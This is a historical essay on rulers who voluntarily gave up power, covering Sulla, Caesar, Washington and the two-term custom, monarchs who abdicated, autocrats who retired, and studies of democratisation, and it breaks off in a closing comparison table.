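After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. Their wars were now far from the city, and Devereaux suggests they could usually deal with a crisis by sending another commander with a bigger army. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate chose a temporary official to hold elections. Sulla instead had him propose a law making Sulla dictator, with the task of writing laws and restoring the republic. The voters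 could hardly refuse, since Sulla's army was killing thousands of his opponents.

Sulla's dictatorship had little in common with the old office. He could put any citizen to death without appeal, his decrees had the force of law, and the tribunes could not obstruct him. He used his power to destroy his enemies, including those named on the published death lists.

The law set no date for Sulla to leave office. Vervaet argues that it still implied an end, since a man appointed to restore the republic should resign once he has restored it, and that Sulla accepted this duty from the start. But only Sulla could decide when the task was complete. Vervaet thinks Sulla always meant to resign, partly because he could have made himself dictator for life and didn't.

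Historians have dated Sulla's resignation anywhere from the middle of 81 BC to the summer of 79. Vervaet puts it at the beginning of 79, which would mean Sulla held supreme power for a little over two years. The main evidence comes from the later historian Appian, who says Sulla was both dictator and consul in 80 and resigned the following year. Cicero also boasted of defending a client in 80 against the influence of Sulla "dominantis" (while Sulla was in control). But inscriptions from 80 give Sulla only the title of consul, and scholars such as Badian and Hinard think he had already stopped being dictator. Vervaet replies that Sulla chose to govern as consul that year to show that normal politics was returning.

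How much Sulla gave up depends on when he resigned. If he resigned late in 81, he knew he would soon be consul, with official attendants and the right to command. If he resigned early in 79, after refusing another consulship, he became a private citizen.

Appian writes that Sulla made a speech in the Forum and offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked. He sent away the attendants who carried his rods and axes, dismissed his bodyguard and walked about with a few friends while the crowd stared. Only one boy insulted him, and followed him home. Sulla supposedly remarked that the boy would stop any later holder of such power from giving it up. The remark sounds like something a writer invented after Caesar. Sulla later retired to an estate at Cumae, where he hunted and fished until he died in 78 BC.

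Sulla was in less danger after resigning the dictatorship than it might seem. Many of the people with most reason to attack him were dead or in exile. He had also settled his veterans on confiscated land in Italy, which they could expect to lose if his enemies returned. Appian still thought the resignation brave, because relatives of the dead were in Rome and Sulla had stripped whole towns of their walls and land.

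Sulla did not keep control of politics after he left. In the elections of 79, Marcus Aemilius Lepidus won a consulship against Sulla's wishes, with energetic help from Sulla's former general Pompey. Sulla scolded Pompey and did nothing else. The election was close to a direct test of how much power he still had. His laws remained, however, and Lepidus told the people that they were still living under Sulla's tyranny.

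Jérôme Carcopino proposed that Sulla wanted to be king and that Pompey and other allies forced him out, which would mean he did not give up power voluntarily. Vervaet rejects this because the ancient accounts put the resignation well before the quarrel over Lepidus, and Appian says that nobody interfered with Sulla. The surviving evidence suggests that Sulla could have stayed in power and knew it. He is a much stronger example of a ruler giving up power than Cincinnatus, and among later rulers of Rome only Diocletian had a comparably famous retirement.

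### Caesar stays

Julius Caesar took the dictatorship as Sulla had, but never gave it up for good. In 49 BC, after he had marched on Rome with his army, a praetor (the magistrate ranking below a consul) proposed the law that first made him dictator. By his own account he resigned after eleven days, sooner than Cincinnatus had, but he kept the army and was dictator again the next year. Vervaet notes that this second appointment, in late 48, was the first for a full year. In February 44 Caesar became dictator for life.

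| | Dictators before 201 BC | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul's nomination | A law backed by his army | Laws passed after his march on Rome |
| Time limit | End of the task, at most six months | None; he judged when the task was done | A year at a time from 48, then life |
| New laws | Needed an assembly's vote | By decree | By decree |
| Tribunes | Outside his authority | Could not obstruct him | Faced threats of violence |
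| End | Resignation | Resignation, probably early 79 | Assassination in March 44 |

Devereaux thinks many of Caesar's supporters in the Senate had hoped he would eventually resign, as Sulla had, and that his title of dictator for life helped drive senators to kill him. Mark Antony then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and made accepting the office a capital crime.

The most important change between the old dictators and the time of Sulla and Caesar was that generals kept their armies much longer. Rome now had more wars than magistrates to fight them, so commanders stayed in the field for years. Sulla had been in command for three years by 88 BC, when his opponents took his next campaign from him and he marched on Rome. He then led the same army abroad from 87 to 83. Caesar led his army in Gaul from 58 to 50. Devereaux attributes the soldiers' loyalty more to these long commands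 than to the growth of a professional army, the explanation historians often give, because many soldiers still came from the traditional draft.

Losing had also become more dangerous. Both consuls who fought Sulla in 82 died as a result. Sulla's soldiers had reason to fear defeat too, because their service might then look like a crime against the republic. An early dictator's rivals would probably honour him when he stepped down, but a general in the 80s BC could not count on being left alive, so even one who didn't much want to rule had reasons to keep his army.

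The men who might have restrained a general were fewer and weaker. Sulla had killed many of the Senate's experienced commanders, which left it relying on a handful of men with long special commands, and the leading families had become less willing to compromise. Sulla and Caesar each took Rome as consul or proconsul (a governor with a consul's powers) before becoming dictator. The dictatorship gave legal form to power their armies had already won, so restoring the six-month rule alone would probably have made little difference.

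### Individuals and institutions

The old dictatorship is good evidence that institutions can repeatedly get ambitious men to hand back great power. We can learn little from it about the men's character, because selfish and public-spirited dictators had the same reasons to leave office.

Sulla's case is more informative about character because much of what had constrained earlier dictators was gone. He controlled the army, the laws and a frightened Senate, and he still resigned. His motive is less clear. Appian thought he had grown tired of power. On Vervaet's reading, he believed that a dictator should finish his task and resign. If so, he followed a Roman custom when nobody could enforce it. That would be a real effect of character, but it depended on what Rome had taught him about the purpose of an office, and it didn't make him safe to live under.

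Sulla's resignation did not bind anyone else. Devereaux thinks Sulla imagined the new dictatorship as an office for himself alone, and that this was foolish because no law could undo the precedent he had set. Just over thirty years later, Caesar had himself made dictator by law, with the same power to rule by decree, and could decide for himself whether to resign as Sulla had.

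## Washington's two departures

George Washington gave up power twice. In December 1783, with the War of Independence won, he resigned as commander of the Continental Army. In September 1796 he announced that he would not seek a third term as president. He almost certainly couldn't have become king in 1783. He could probably have stayed president in 1797, but by then he badly wanted to leave. Admirers often obscure this by merging the two departures into one story about a man who could have been king and went home to his farm.

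### The crown that nobody offered

The story that Washington was offered a crown comes from a letter Colonel Lewis Nicola sent him on 22 May 1782. The main British army in America had surrendered at Yorktown seven months earlier, but peace talks dragged on and Congress was failing to pay its troops. Historians long wrote that Nicola, speaking for a group of officers, asked Washington to overthrow Congress and make himself king. Haggard (2002) reread the letter for *The Nicola Affair* and found a milder and odder plan.

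Nicola, who was 65 and commanded a corps of invalid soldiers, wanted Congress to make good the army's lost pay and to obtain land west of the frontier. Veterans who settled there would form a separate state under whatever government they liked. He thought republics used their resources badly in war, and he hoped the settlers would prefer a limited monarchy. He added that the abilities that had led the army to victory would be the most likely to guide it in peace. If people disliked the word "king", the head of state could have a milder title.

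Nicola was therefore suggesting that Washington might one day rule a settlement that didn't exist. Furr (2007) notes in *Col. Lewis Nicola's Letter to George Washington of May 22, 1782* that Nicola had no crown to give. Haggard finds no sign that Nicola spoke for other officers or tried to recruit them.

Washington answered the same day. In *Letter from George Washington to Lewis Nicola (1782)*, he told Nicola that "you could not have found a person to whom your schemes are more disagreeable", and promised to press the army's claims by constitutional means. Nicola wrote three more letters within a week to apologise and explain himself.

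Washington's reply to Nicola is better evidence of his character than such a small temptation would suggest, because he wrote it in private. When the historian William Gordon asked to print it in 1788, Washington told him to leave it concealed, since he had only done his duty and deserved "no particular credit". But he had asked two aides to certify his file copy in 1782, so he had at least considered that someone might one day read it. He also told Gordon that he remembered "several applications" of this kind. If he was right, Nicola's letter may not have been the most serious proposal he received.

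### Newburgh and the unpaid army

Washington had a better opportunity in March 1783, when his officers were camped near Newburgh, New York. Most had gone months without pay and some years, according to Teaching American History's *The Newburgh Address*, and many doubted that Congress would honour its promised pension of half pay for life. Three officers had taken a petition to Philadelphia that winter, with barely veiled warnings of mutiny, but had failed to get the pensions.

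On 10 March an anonymous address circulated in the camp. Major John Armstrong, an aide to General Horatio Gates, had written it. He urged the officers to send Congress an ultimatum. If peace came, the army should refuse to disband until Congress met its demands. If the war went on, the army should withdraw to unsettled country, invite Washington to lead it, and leave Congress without defenders.

Washington called a meeting for 15 March and surprised the officers by attending. In the speech, reproduced in the American Battlefield Trust's *Newburgh Address*, he first rebuked the anonymous author. He later objected that if the army marched into the wilderness, the men would have to abandon their wives and children or take them along to starve. He called turning the army on Congress so shocking that "humanity revolts at the idea". While reading out a letter, he stopped to find his spectacles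 and remarked that he had grown grey in the army's service and was now going blind. *The journals of Major Samuel Shaw* describe tears in every eye. After he left, the officers voted their confidence in Congress and condemned the anonymous address.

Historians disagree about how close this came to a coup, and Haggard sets out the two main views. Richard Kohn thinks politicians in Congress who wanted a stronger central government encouraged a real mutiny and then made sure it failed. Paul David Nelson and Edward Skeen think Gates's circle used wild language only to get the army paid. Neither account includes a plan to crown Washington. Armstrong had even told the officers to suspect anyone who advised more patience, and most readers think he meant Washington.

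Even if Washington had joined them, the lack of pay that gave the army a motive to rebel would also have made a long rebellion hard to sustain. Alexander Hamilton, then in Congress, had warned him that from June the army might have to "subsist itself", which meant taking what it needed from the people it was supposed to protect. A usurper would also have gained little by capturing Congress, which could not make the states obey it or send it money. He would still have had to subdue thirteen state governments. Sulla, by contrast, gained control of an empire's government when he took Rome.

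By December even the army had mostly gone. *Genll Washington's Farewell Orders*, dated 2 November, refer to a proclamation by Congress discharging the troops who had enlisted for the war. When Washington came before Congress at Annapolis on 23 December, he could perhaps have kept command of a small peacetime force, or delayed resigning while he bargained for something, but he could not have become king. The command he gave up was about to lose its purpose. American Heritage describes his hands shaking as he asked for "the indulgence of retiring". In his *Resignation Address* he took leave of "all the employments of public life", and he went home to Mount Vernon, his estate in Virginia.

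A selfish general with sound judgement would probably have resigned that December too, so Washington's conduct in March is more revealing. He agreed that the officers had a just claim, and he could have let their anger grow and then demanded something from Congress in return for calming it. Instead, he used his influence to end the threat before Congress had paid anything.

### Why he left the presidency

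Washington had less power to give up in 1783 than he did as president. By 1796 the electors had unanimously chosen him for two terms, and the Constitution set no limit on how many he could serve. He probably could have stayed in office just by letting people vote for him again.

Washington had been reluctant to become president. In his *Letter from George Washington to Marquis de LaFayette (1788)* he said he wanted only to live and die "an honest man on my own farm". He added that refusing an office nobody had yet offered him would make him look like the fox who called the grapes sour. A month before his inauguration, according to the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, he wrote that he felt as though he were going to his execution. The essay *What Washington Thought of a Third Term* says he meant to stay for two years at most.

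In May 1792, near the end of his first term, Washington asked James Madison to draft a farewell address. Madison's notes, which Ross (2022) quotes in *This Day in History*, record Washington saying that his health was failing, and perhaps his mind, and that he found the work scarcely tolerable. His advisers begged him to stay. The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to George Washington (1792)* warned that quarrels over the public debt might split the Union, and argued that North and South would "hang together, if they have you to hang on". Jefferson acknowledged how much Washington longed for home and suggested that he could leave after one or two more sessions of Congress. Hamilton told him that leaving now would be "critically hazardous to your own reputation". Washington gave in and served four more years.

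Washington's decision in 1792 to give up his retirement for the public good makes his decision in 1796 easier to interpret. Under the earlier decision rule, a ruler who values retirement more than ruling leaves even when he is certain he could stay. Washington seems to have preferred retirement since 1792 at the latest. He did give up power in 1796, and he kept no office from which to control his successor, but he wasn't resisting much of a temptation.

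By 1796 Washington was 64 and newspapers were attacking him bitterly. John Jay, who had just negotiated a disputed treaty with Britain, urged him to stay in office until the trouble passed. Washington replied in May that these troubles and his age had "worn away my mind more than my body", according to a letter quoted in *What Washington Thought of a Third Term*. He complained about his critics in his notes for the Farewell Address. Hamilton wrote a calmer version, which Washington preferred with "an eye toward posterity", according to *Washington’s Farewell Advice to the Nation* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2017).

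Some historians have suspected that Washington left office because he had become unpopular. But according to an old article in Utah Digital Newspapers, he had already decided to go in 1792, when he was still the country's idol. This shows that the later attacks on him didn't create his wish to retire. They may still explain why his friends could talk him out of it in 1792 but not in 1796, though he was also four years older by then, which might explain it too.

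There is less evidence that Washington thought two terms should be the limit. Mount Vernon's *George Washington's Farewell Address* says he feared that if he died in office, Americans would come to see the presidency as a job for life. That may be right, and he did die in December 1799, more than a year before a third term would have ended. But in 1788 he told Lafayette that he saw no sense in barring a man from office if everyone thought him the fittest to serve in some great emergency. The 1792 draft of his farewell contained a clause in favour of rotation in office, and *What Washington Thought of a Third Term* describes how it disappeared from the final text. When friends wanted him to stay, Washington told them that he was old and tired. The essay argues that if he had objected to further terms on principle, he would have used that objection to silence them.

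This is a good argument against a fixed rule, but Washington could have had a more modest public reason for leaving. Jefferson acknowledged in 1792 that the country would someday have to learn to "walk alone", and that it would be safer to try while Washington was alive to help. Washington could have agreed with that and still seen nothing wrong with a third term in wartime.

### Fame as a reward for leaving

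Washington also gained something by leaving. He wanted later generations to admire him, and Congress, in its reply to his resignation, promised that "the glory of your virtues will not terminate with your military command" (American Revolution Institute, *United States Congress to George Washington December 23 1783*, 2021).

Fame can be added to the decision rule. Let F be the value a ruler places on the extra fame he would get by leaving. With the other symbols as before, he leaves when

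R + F > p × S + (1 − p) × O

For the very secure ruler in the earlier example, trying to stay was worth 97 and retirement was worth 80. He leaves if the fame from leaving is worth more than 17 to him.

F also depends on p. People give more credit to a ruler who plainly could have stayed than to one who was about to fall. Most selfish reasons for leaving weaken as a ruler becomes more secure, but the prospect of credit becomes a stronger reason. It could therefore influence the rulers who don't fear being overthrown.

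Concern for reputation leads a ruler to step down only if the people whose opinion he values admire departures. Washington's contemporaries had grown up on the story of Cincinnatus, the Roman dictator who gave up power, and compared Washington to him at once. Hamilton's warning in 1792 shows that the same concern could equally keep Washington in office. The reward also shrinks with repetition, since a president gains no lasting fame for leaving on time once many others have done so.

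The most famous tribute to Washington is a remark attributed to George III, the king he had defeated. The Library of Congress's *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"?* (2022) traces it to Benjamin West, an American painter at the British court, who told the story to two people who wrote it down. One of them, the artist Joseph Farington, recorded in December 1799 that the king had asked West in the summer of 1782 what Washington would do if America became independent. West guessed that he would retire to private life, and the king said that if he did, he would be the greatest man in the world.

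Rufus King, the American minister in London, had heard a different account in May 1797. In that version, George III said that Washington's retirement from the presidency, together with what had gone before, made him "the greatest character of the age". King even noted that George III had said nothing to West about Washington's resignation from the army. McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* nevertheless uses the 1797 wording in its account of the 1783 resignation.

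The Library of Congress suggests that West may have merged several conversations, and sees no real doubt about what the king said. That seems too generous, since both versions depend on one man's memory and differ in wording and occasion. George III probably did say something admiring. He had a personal reason to be interested, because he had considered abdicating after the war but kept his crown.

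Washington's desire for fame need not mean that he left for selfish reasons, because a man who wants fame still has to decide what he wants to be famous for. Caesar pursued fame through conquest, while Washington wanted the good opinion of people who admired restraint. It is hard to care about their opinion for a lifetime without sharing some of their standards. On this view, wanting the right kind of fame is part of good character.

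That is mostly persuasive, although wanting praise isn't the same as wanting to deserve it. The two motives would lead to different behavior when nobody was watching, or when the audience started to admire something worse. Washington kept his reply to Nicola private and later declined to publish it, which is some evidence that he wanted to deserve praise. His admirers never asked him to seize power, so the second case went untested.

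### The two-term custom

Washington's example was not enough to bind later presidents, and the United States eventually needed a written limit. The custom of leaving after two terms lasted until 1940, but much of the principle behind it came from Jefferson, who had wanted the Constitution to require rotation in office. Washington had opposed that requirement, and he left because he was tired. Jefferson turned Washington's departure into a rule in 1807, when state legislatures asked him to stand for a third term. He refused, citing it as a precedent and arguing that without a limit, in law or in practice, the office would become one for life. Madison, James Monroe and Andrew Jackson also left after two terms.

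Ulysses Grant was the first to seriously test Washington's two-term precedent. He left office in 1877 after two terms, then let his supporters seek the Republican nomination for him in 1880. He led on the first ballot but never reached a majority, and the delegates chose James Garfield on the 36th. Many delegates objected to a third term on principle, while others preferred a rival or remembered the scandals of Grant's administration. Grant was willing to serve again, although a federal court in 2020, quoted by the American watchdog group CREW, listed him among the popular presidents who were unwilling to seek a third term.

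Theodore Roosevelt served most of William McKinley's term after McKinley was assassinated, then won his own in 1904. After that win, he praised the "wise custom" of two terms and promised not to run again. The pledge was Theodore's, though Mulholland (2025) attributes it to Franklin Roosevelt in *The Twice and Future President*. Theodore ran anyway in 1912, and his defenders said the custom only ruled out three terms in a row. He lost the Republican nomination, ran for a new party and came second to Woodrow Wilson. The split in the Republican vote hurt him so much that his defeat is weak evidence of how strongly voters felt about the custom.

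Franklin Roosevelt broke the two-term tradition in 1940. France had fallen to Germany that summer, and he argued that the emergency required him to serve. Voters gave him a third term, then a fourth in 1944, and he died in office in April 1945. His justification was close to the exception Washington had defended to Lafayette, so he broke with Washington's example but roughly followed Washington's stated opinion. An example can't easily bind successors, because they can decide for themselves what it means.

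The custom depended on other people to enforce it. Delegates did so in 1880, at least in part, but in 1940 neither the Democratic Party nor the voters did. Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment in 1947, and enough states had ratified it by February 1951. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, or more than once after serving over two years of someone else's term. These limits would have ruled out both Grant in 1880 and Theodore Roosevelt in 1912.

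Party advantage was a large part of why the Twenty-second Amendment passed. According to CREW's history, Republicans generally pushed for ratification and Democrats resisted, though 41 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Massachusetts voters backed a two-term limit in an advisory referendum in 1948, but the state Senate rejected the amendment the next year on a tie-breaking vote by its Democratic president. A senator in Washington State shared George Washington's worry that a term limit might remove a president during a crisis.

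Donald Trump, who won his second term in 2024, has reopened the question of a third. In March 2025 he said he was "not joking" about a third term and that there were "methods" to get one. Mulholland notes that Trump's family company was selling "Trump 2028" hats within his first hundred days back in office. A Republican congressman proposed a constitutional amendment allowing a third term, except for anyone who had already won two in a row. It would let Trump run again but not Barack Obama, and it has little chance of getting the required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

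The supposed loophole in the Twenty-second Amendment is the word "elected". Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant argued in 1999 that the amendment stops a two-term president from winning another presidential election but not from reaching the office another way, such as becoming vice president and taking over when the president resigns. But the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from the vice presidency. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes someone who can't be elected president, and no court has had to decide. CREW still took the possibility of a 2028 run by Trump seriously in its review of the 75 years since ratification. It quotes him as saying "I guess I'm not allowed to run", and then, "So we'll see what happens."

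## Monarchs who abdicated and autocrats who retired

Washington could leave in 1797 by not standing for another term. Monarchs and autocrats had no end of term to wait for, so each had to choose when to leave. Most left because they were ill or worn out, wanted to install an heir while they were alive to help, or believed that the state needed a different kind of government. Often they had more than one of these reasons, and several gave up the title but went on ruling.

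### Illness, exhaustion and wanting out

Diocletian abdicated on 1 May 305 after twenty years as Roman emperor, in front of his soldiers outside Nicomedia in modern Turkey. He told them in tears that he was weak and needed rest. The Christian writer Lactantius, in *De mortibus persecutorum* ("On the Deaths of the Persecutors"), describes an illness of almost a year that left Diocletian hardly recognisable and at times insane.

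Lactantius also claims that Galerius, Diocletian's junior emperor, forced him out by threatening war. In this account, Diocletian protested that retirement would be unsafe because he must have made many enemies in so long a reign, then wept and gave in. If this is true, he did not leave voluntarily, but scholars doubt the account because Lactantius hated Galerius, who had persecuted Christians. Other evidence suggests that Diocletian planned his retirement before he fell ill, though the illness may have determined the date. He had set up a system of two senior emperors, each with a junior colleague who would succeed him. In late 303, before the illness began, his co-emperor Maximian reportedly swore in the temple of Jupiter to retire with him.

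The best evidence that Diocletian meant to give up power is that he refused to take it back. By 308 his system had collapsed into civil war, and at a conference at Carnuntum, on the Danube, people begged him to rule again. He supposedly replied that they would never ask if they could see the cabbages he had planted. The line may be invented, but he did go back to his palace in Dalmatia. He had little influence left, and could not protect his daughter when the emperor Maximinus exiled her. According to *De mortibus persecutorum*, he also saw his own portraits come down, because Constantine had ordered the removal of Maximian's and artists had usually painted Diocletian and Maximian together.

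Maximian resigned on the same day as Diocletian, but in late 306 he joined his son Maxentius's revolt and called himself emperor again. Galerius made him step down at Carnuntum, and in 310 Maximian rebelled against Constantine, who forced him to kill himself. Both emperors had performed the same act in May 305, and an observer at the time could not have told which of them was willing to live without power.

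Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Netherlands, much of Italy and the Holy Roman Empire, gave up his lands in stages. He handed the Netherlands to his son Philip at a ceremony in Brussels in October 1555 and gave him Spain in January 1556. He left the empire to his brother Ferdinand, although the German electors did not accept this until 1558. Charles was 55 and crippled by gout. He had recently failed to retake Metz from the French and had failed to restore religious unity in Germany. He retired to a house beside the monastery of Yuste in Spain and refused to leave when Philip asked for his help, but he kept reading dispatches, sent advice and helped raise money for Philip's war. He died at Yuste in 1558.

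In the earlier decision rule, illness lowers S, the value of staying in power. A ruler in constant pain may prefer a quiet house to another decade of government. He gives up as much power as a healthy ruler would, but he wants it less.

Christina of Sweden was 27 when she abdicated in June 1654. She had told her council in 1651 that she intended to abdicate, but they persuaded her to stay. She did not want to marry, and she was drawn to Catholicism, which a Swedish monarch could not practise. She arranged for her cousin Charles Gustav to succeed her and kept the income from several territories.

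Christina knew she could have remained queen by hiding her religion. After abdicating, she plotted with France to become queen of Naples, and later sought election to the throne of Poland. When her cousin died in 1660, she returned to Sweden and claimed the succession in case his young son died too. The Swedish estates made her renounce the throne again. She seems to have objected more to the conditions attached to the Swedish throne than to power itself.

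### Installing an heir

A ruler who dies in office leaves his heir to deal with rivals alone. If he abdicates instead, he can use his reputation to support the heir and correct the heir's early mistakes. But he can help only if people still listen to him, so a ruler who abdicates to help his heir has a motive to keep some power.

In 1444 the Ottoman sultan Murad II, aged about 40, made peace with Hungary and abdicated in favour of his surviving son, Mehmed, who was 12. Murad was exhausted by war, and his favourite son had recently died. The peace soon failed, and the grand vizier, Halil Pasha, called Murad back to lead the army, which he led to victory at Varna that November. In 1446 the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, revolted in Edirne after the government debased the coinage. Halil, who may have encouraged the revolt, persuaded Murad to take back the throne, which he kept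 until he died in 1451.

Murad doesn't seem to have schemed to return as Maximian did. Most people had gone on treating him as the real ruler, so he met little resistance when he came back. Mehmed later proved capable by conquering Constantinople, but in 1444 he was too young to control his father's ministers.

In Japan, abdication became a way to rule. Emperor Shirakawa gave the throne to his young son at the end of 1086 and dominated the court until his own death in 1129, through the reigns of three emperors. Reigning emperors spent much of their time on ritual. The Fujiwara family had long governed for them by marrying its daughters to emperors and acting as regent for their sons. A retired emperor escaped the ritual and could control a child emperor himself, as the boy's father or grandfather. He also had his own officials, estates and armed followers.

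Toba and Go-Shirakawa later ruled in the same way. In 1221, 23 years after abdicating, Go-Toba raised an army against the military government at Kamakura, and he went into exile when he lost. Counting abdications would overstate how restrained medieval Japan's rulers were, because many retired emperors gave up only the throne. Akihito's abdication in 2019 isn't good evidence of restraint either, because he had no governing power to give up.

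### Believing that the state needed a different order

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, was 51 and popular when he abdicated in December 2006. He had been reducing his own power for years. In 1998 he handed daily government to a cabinet approved by the National Assembly and had the assembly accept the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. In 2001 he ordered work on a written constitution. Bhutan held its first general election in March 2008, during his son's reign.

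Many Bhutanese told the king they wanted him to keep ruling. He answered that a country should not depend on one person chosen by birth rather than merit. The constitution adopted in 2008 requires kings to retire at 65 and gives parliament and voters a way to remove one.

He gave the crown to his son, as Murad did, but his son inherited a much weaker office. The troubles of the monarchy in neighbouring Nepal may have taught him prudence, though his reforms of 1998 came well before Nepal's crisis became acute. A stronger reservation is that he was not a gentle ruler, despite his willingness to limit his power. In the early 1990s his government stripped many Nepali-speaking people of their citizenship, and about 100,000 ended up in refugee camps in Nepal.

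Léopold Sédar Senghor, Senegal's president since 1960, resigned on the last day of 1980, when he was 74. A constitutional change of 1976 had made the prime minister his automatic successor, so Abdou Diouf took over without an election. Senghor had chosen his heir, but he also gave up the leadership of the ruling party within weeks and went to live mostly in France. Diouf soon legalised more parties than Senghor had allowed and sidelined some of Senghor's old allies, but Senghor did not try to return. The economy was in trouble when he left, but he had won re-election easily in 1978 and faced no serious threat of removal.

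### Leaving the presidency and keeping the party

Julius Nyerere left the presidency of Tanzania in 1985 but until 1990 chaired its only legal party, which was formally superior to the government. In 1986 his successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, nevertheless reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund on the kind of terms Nyerere had long resisted. In the 1990s, when he no longer held any office, Nyerere helped stop a plan for a separate government for mainland Tanzania. His influence over his successor may have depended more on his reputation than on his post.

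Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon tried to keep some of his power after resigning as president, but lost it. He resigned in November 1982, citing his health, and gave the office to his prime minister, Paul Biya. Some of his supporters later claimed that doctors had misled him about how ill he was. Ahidjo remained party chairman and argued that the party should set policy for the government to carry out, but Biya disagreed. In August 1983 Biya announced that he had uncovered a plot, and Ahidjo, who was in France, resigned as chairman. A court sentenced Ahidjo to death in his absence, though Biya commuted the sentence. Part of the presidential guard attempted a coup in April 1984, which Ahidjo denied organising. He died in Senegal in 1989. Biya won an eighth term in 2025, aged 92.

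Ahidjo apparently wanted to give up the work of governing but not the final say. Once Biya, whom he had promoted, controlled appointments and the police, party officials had more reason to obey Biya than to obey Ahidjo.

Nursultan Nazarbayev made more careful arrangements when he resigned as president of Kazakhstan in March 2019, after almost three decades in power. He remained chairman of the Security Council, a post that a law had granted him for life, and leader of the ruling party. His daughter became speaker of the Senate. A decree that October required his successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, to get Nazarbayev's agreement before appointing most ministers.

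These arrangements lasted less than three years. During violent unrest in January 2022, Tokayev took over the Security Council, and a referendum that June removed Nazarbayev's special status from the constitution. Nazarbayev eventually lost power, but his 2019 resignation is not evidence that he was willing to give it up.

### Autocrats who opened their regimes

An autocrat can also give up power by allowing free elections. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, asked how often rulers had done this deliberately and how often by mistake. He started with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that counted as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions, then dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform, leaving 270. He summarised each from histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources, and rated his confidence that a ruler's mistake had contributed to it.

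Treisman defines a mistake as a choice made when another feasible option had a higher expected payoff, given the objective odds. A ruler can therefore reason well and still make a mistake because his information is wrong. The shares below are averages across the eight definitions.

| Path to democracy | How it is identified | Average share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The leader was still in place when reforms were announced, and no mistake probably contributed | 23% | 14–31% |
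| Unintended but unavoidable | The leader had already been replaced, and no mistake probably contributed | 3% | 1–6% |
| By mistake | At least one mistake probably contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a plebiscite he was sure he would win, and lost it. Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he thought Britain would not fight. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reinvigorate the Communist Party, but his reforms released conflicts he could not manage. Rulers who could not have avoided losing power are rarer. *Democracy by Mistake*, an Asterisk essay for general readers, gives the example of an Ecuadorian president whom mass protests forced out during the Great Depression. It is hard to see what could have saved him.

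The 23% is not the share of rulers who freely gave up power. Treisman tested five theories of why rulers might choose democracy, such as the fear of revolution or the need to end a deadlock, and only about a third of the deliberate cases fit any of them. In the rest, leaders had other reasons, including international pressure and foreign occupation, and a ruler whose capital is occupied by a foreign army has little freedom to stay in power.

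The mistake category may also include some cases of restraint, because one serious error puts an episode there, whatever the ruler did afterwards. Gorbachev misjudged his reforms, but in 1989 he also declined to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. His earlier error doesn't make that choice any less voluntary.

Knowing the outcome makes a mistake easier to spot. To check his coding, Treisman had an assistant assess 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing his results, and their judgements largely agreed. But both knew the outcomes and used the same sources. Treisman also studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so his sample leaves out dictators who made similar mistakes and stayed in power. The study shows that mistakes are common before democratisation, but not how often such mistakes cause dictators to lose power.

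### Conceding in order to keep winning

Slater and Wong (2012) argue instead that some of the strongest ruling parties chose democracy because they expected to do well in it. A ruling party that allows democracy only has to hold free elections, which it may win, whereas a military government has to leave office.

They argue that a party is most likely to take this risk when it is still much stronger than its opponents but has received a clear warning that it is past its peak. The warning might be a poor election result, an economic crisis, mass protest or pressure from a foreign patron. They call this moment the "bittersweet spot". A party at its peak sees no reason to change, while one that waits too long may face defeat and revenge. These conditions make a concession more likely, but the leaders must still choose to make it.

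An adapted version of the decision rule shows why timing matters. Suppose a party values power at 100, safe opposition at 40 and overthrow at −200. If it has an 85% chance of surviving as a dictatorship, holding on is worth 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (−200) = 55. If it has a chance q of winning free elections, conceding them is worth 100q + 40(1 − q), which exceeds 55 when q is above 25%. If the dictatorship is 99% safe, holding on is worth 97, and conceding is better only if the party's chance of winning is above 95%. A selfish party may therefore refuse elections at the height of its power and accept them a few years later, with no change in its values.

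In *The Strength to Concede*, Slater and Wong (2013) apply the argument to Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, tolerated a new opposition party in 1986 and ended martial law in 1987. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and held the presidency until 2000. In South Korea, Roh Tae-woo promised direct elections after huge protests in June 1987 and won that December with under 37% of the vote, because his opponents were divided. The weakest case is Indonesia, where President B. J. Habibie allowed free elections in 1999 and lost office within months, although his party, Golkar, remained important in coalition governments.

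Treisman interprets the same countries differently. He lists Habibie as a successor whom the dictator Suharto had trusted but whose reforms undermined the old elite. He cites Taiwan's Lee Teng-hui, whom angry party veterans later expelled, as a similar case. He counts South Korea as a probable case of reform to prevent revolution, which suggests its rulers acted more from fear than from confidence.

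Part of this disagreement is about whose decision to judge. Suharto's circle could have made a mistake in choosing Habibie even if calling elections was a sensible strategy for Habibie himself. Slater and Wong's argument requires only the top leader, not most of the party, to see an advantage. Treisman accepts that a ruler who democratises because he expects to dominate has not made a mistake. Historians would need to know what each leader expected before the vote to settle the matter, and later memoirs are poor evidence of that.

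Events since 2012 give the theory mixed support. Slater and Wong thought that Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance to concede in 1998, and it lost power in 2018. They thought Singapore's ruling party was in an ideal position to concede after a mild setback in 2011, but left open whether it would. It has kept winning elections without major democratic reform. The Munk School's *From Development to Democracy*, which describes their later book, adds that rulers must be confident of stability as well as victory.

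If the theory is right, these parties gave up the certainty of ruling but held elections because they expected to stay in power. Their decision to hold elections therefore doesn't show that they were willing to lose. Giving up that certainty was still a real concession, and the Kuomintang did eventually lose the presidency.

### Which departures pass the tests

The judgements below are necessarily rough, especially about what each ruler believed.

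| Ruler | Main motive | Could have stayed? | Believed it? | Gave up residual power? | Later return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diocletian | Illness, planned succession | Probably | Probably | Yes | Refused one |
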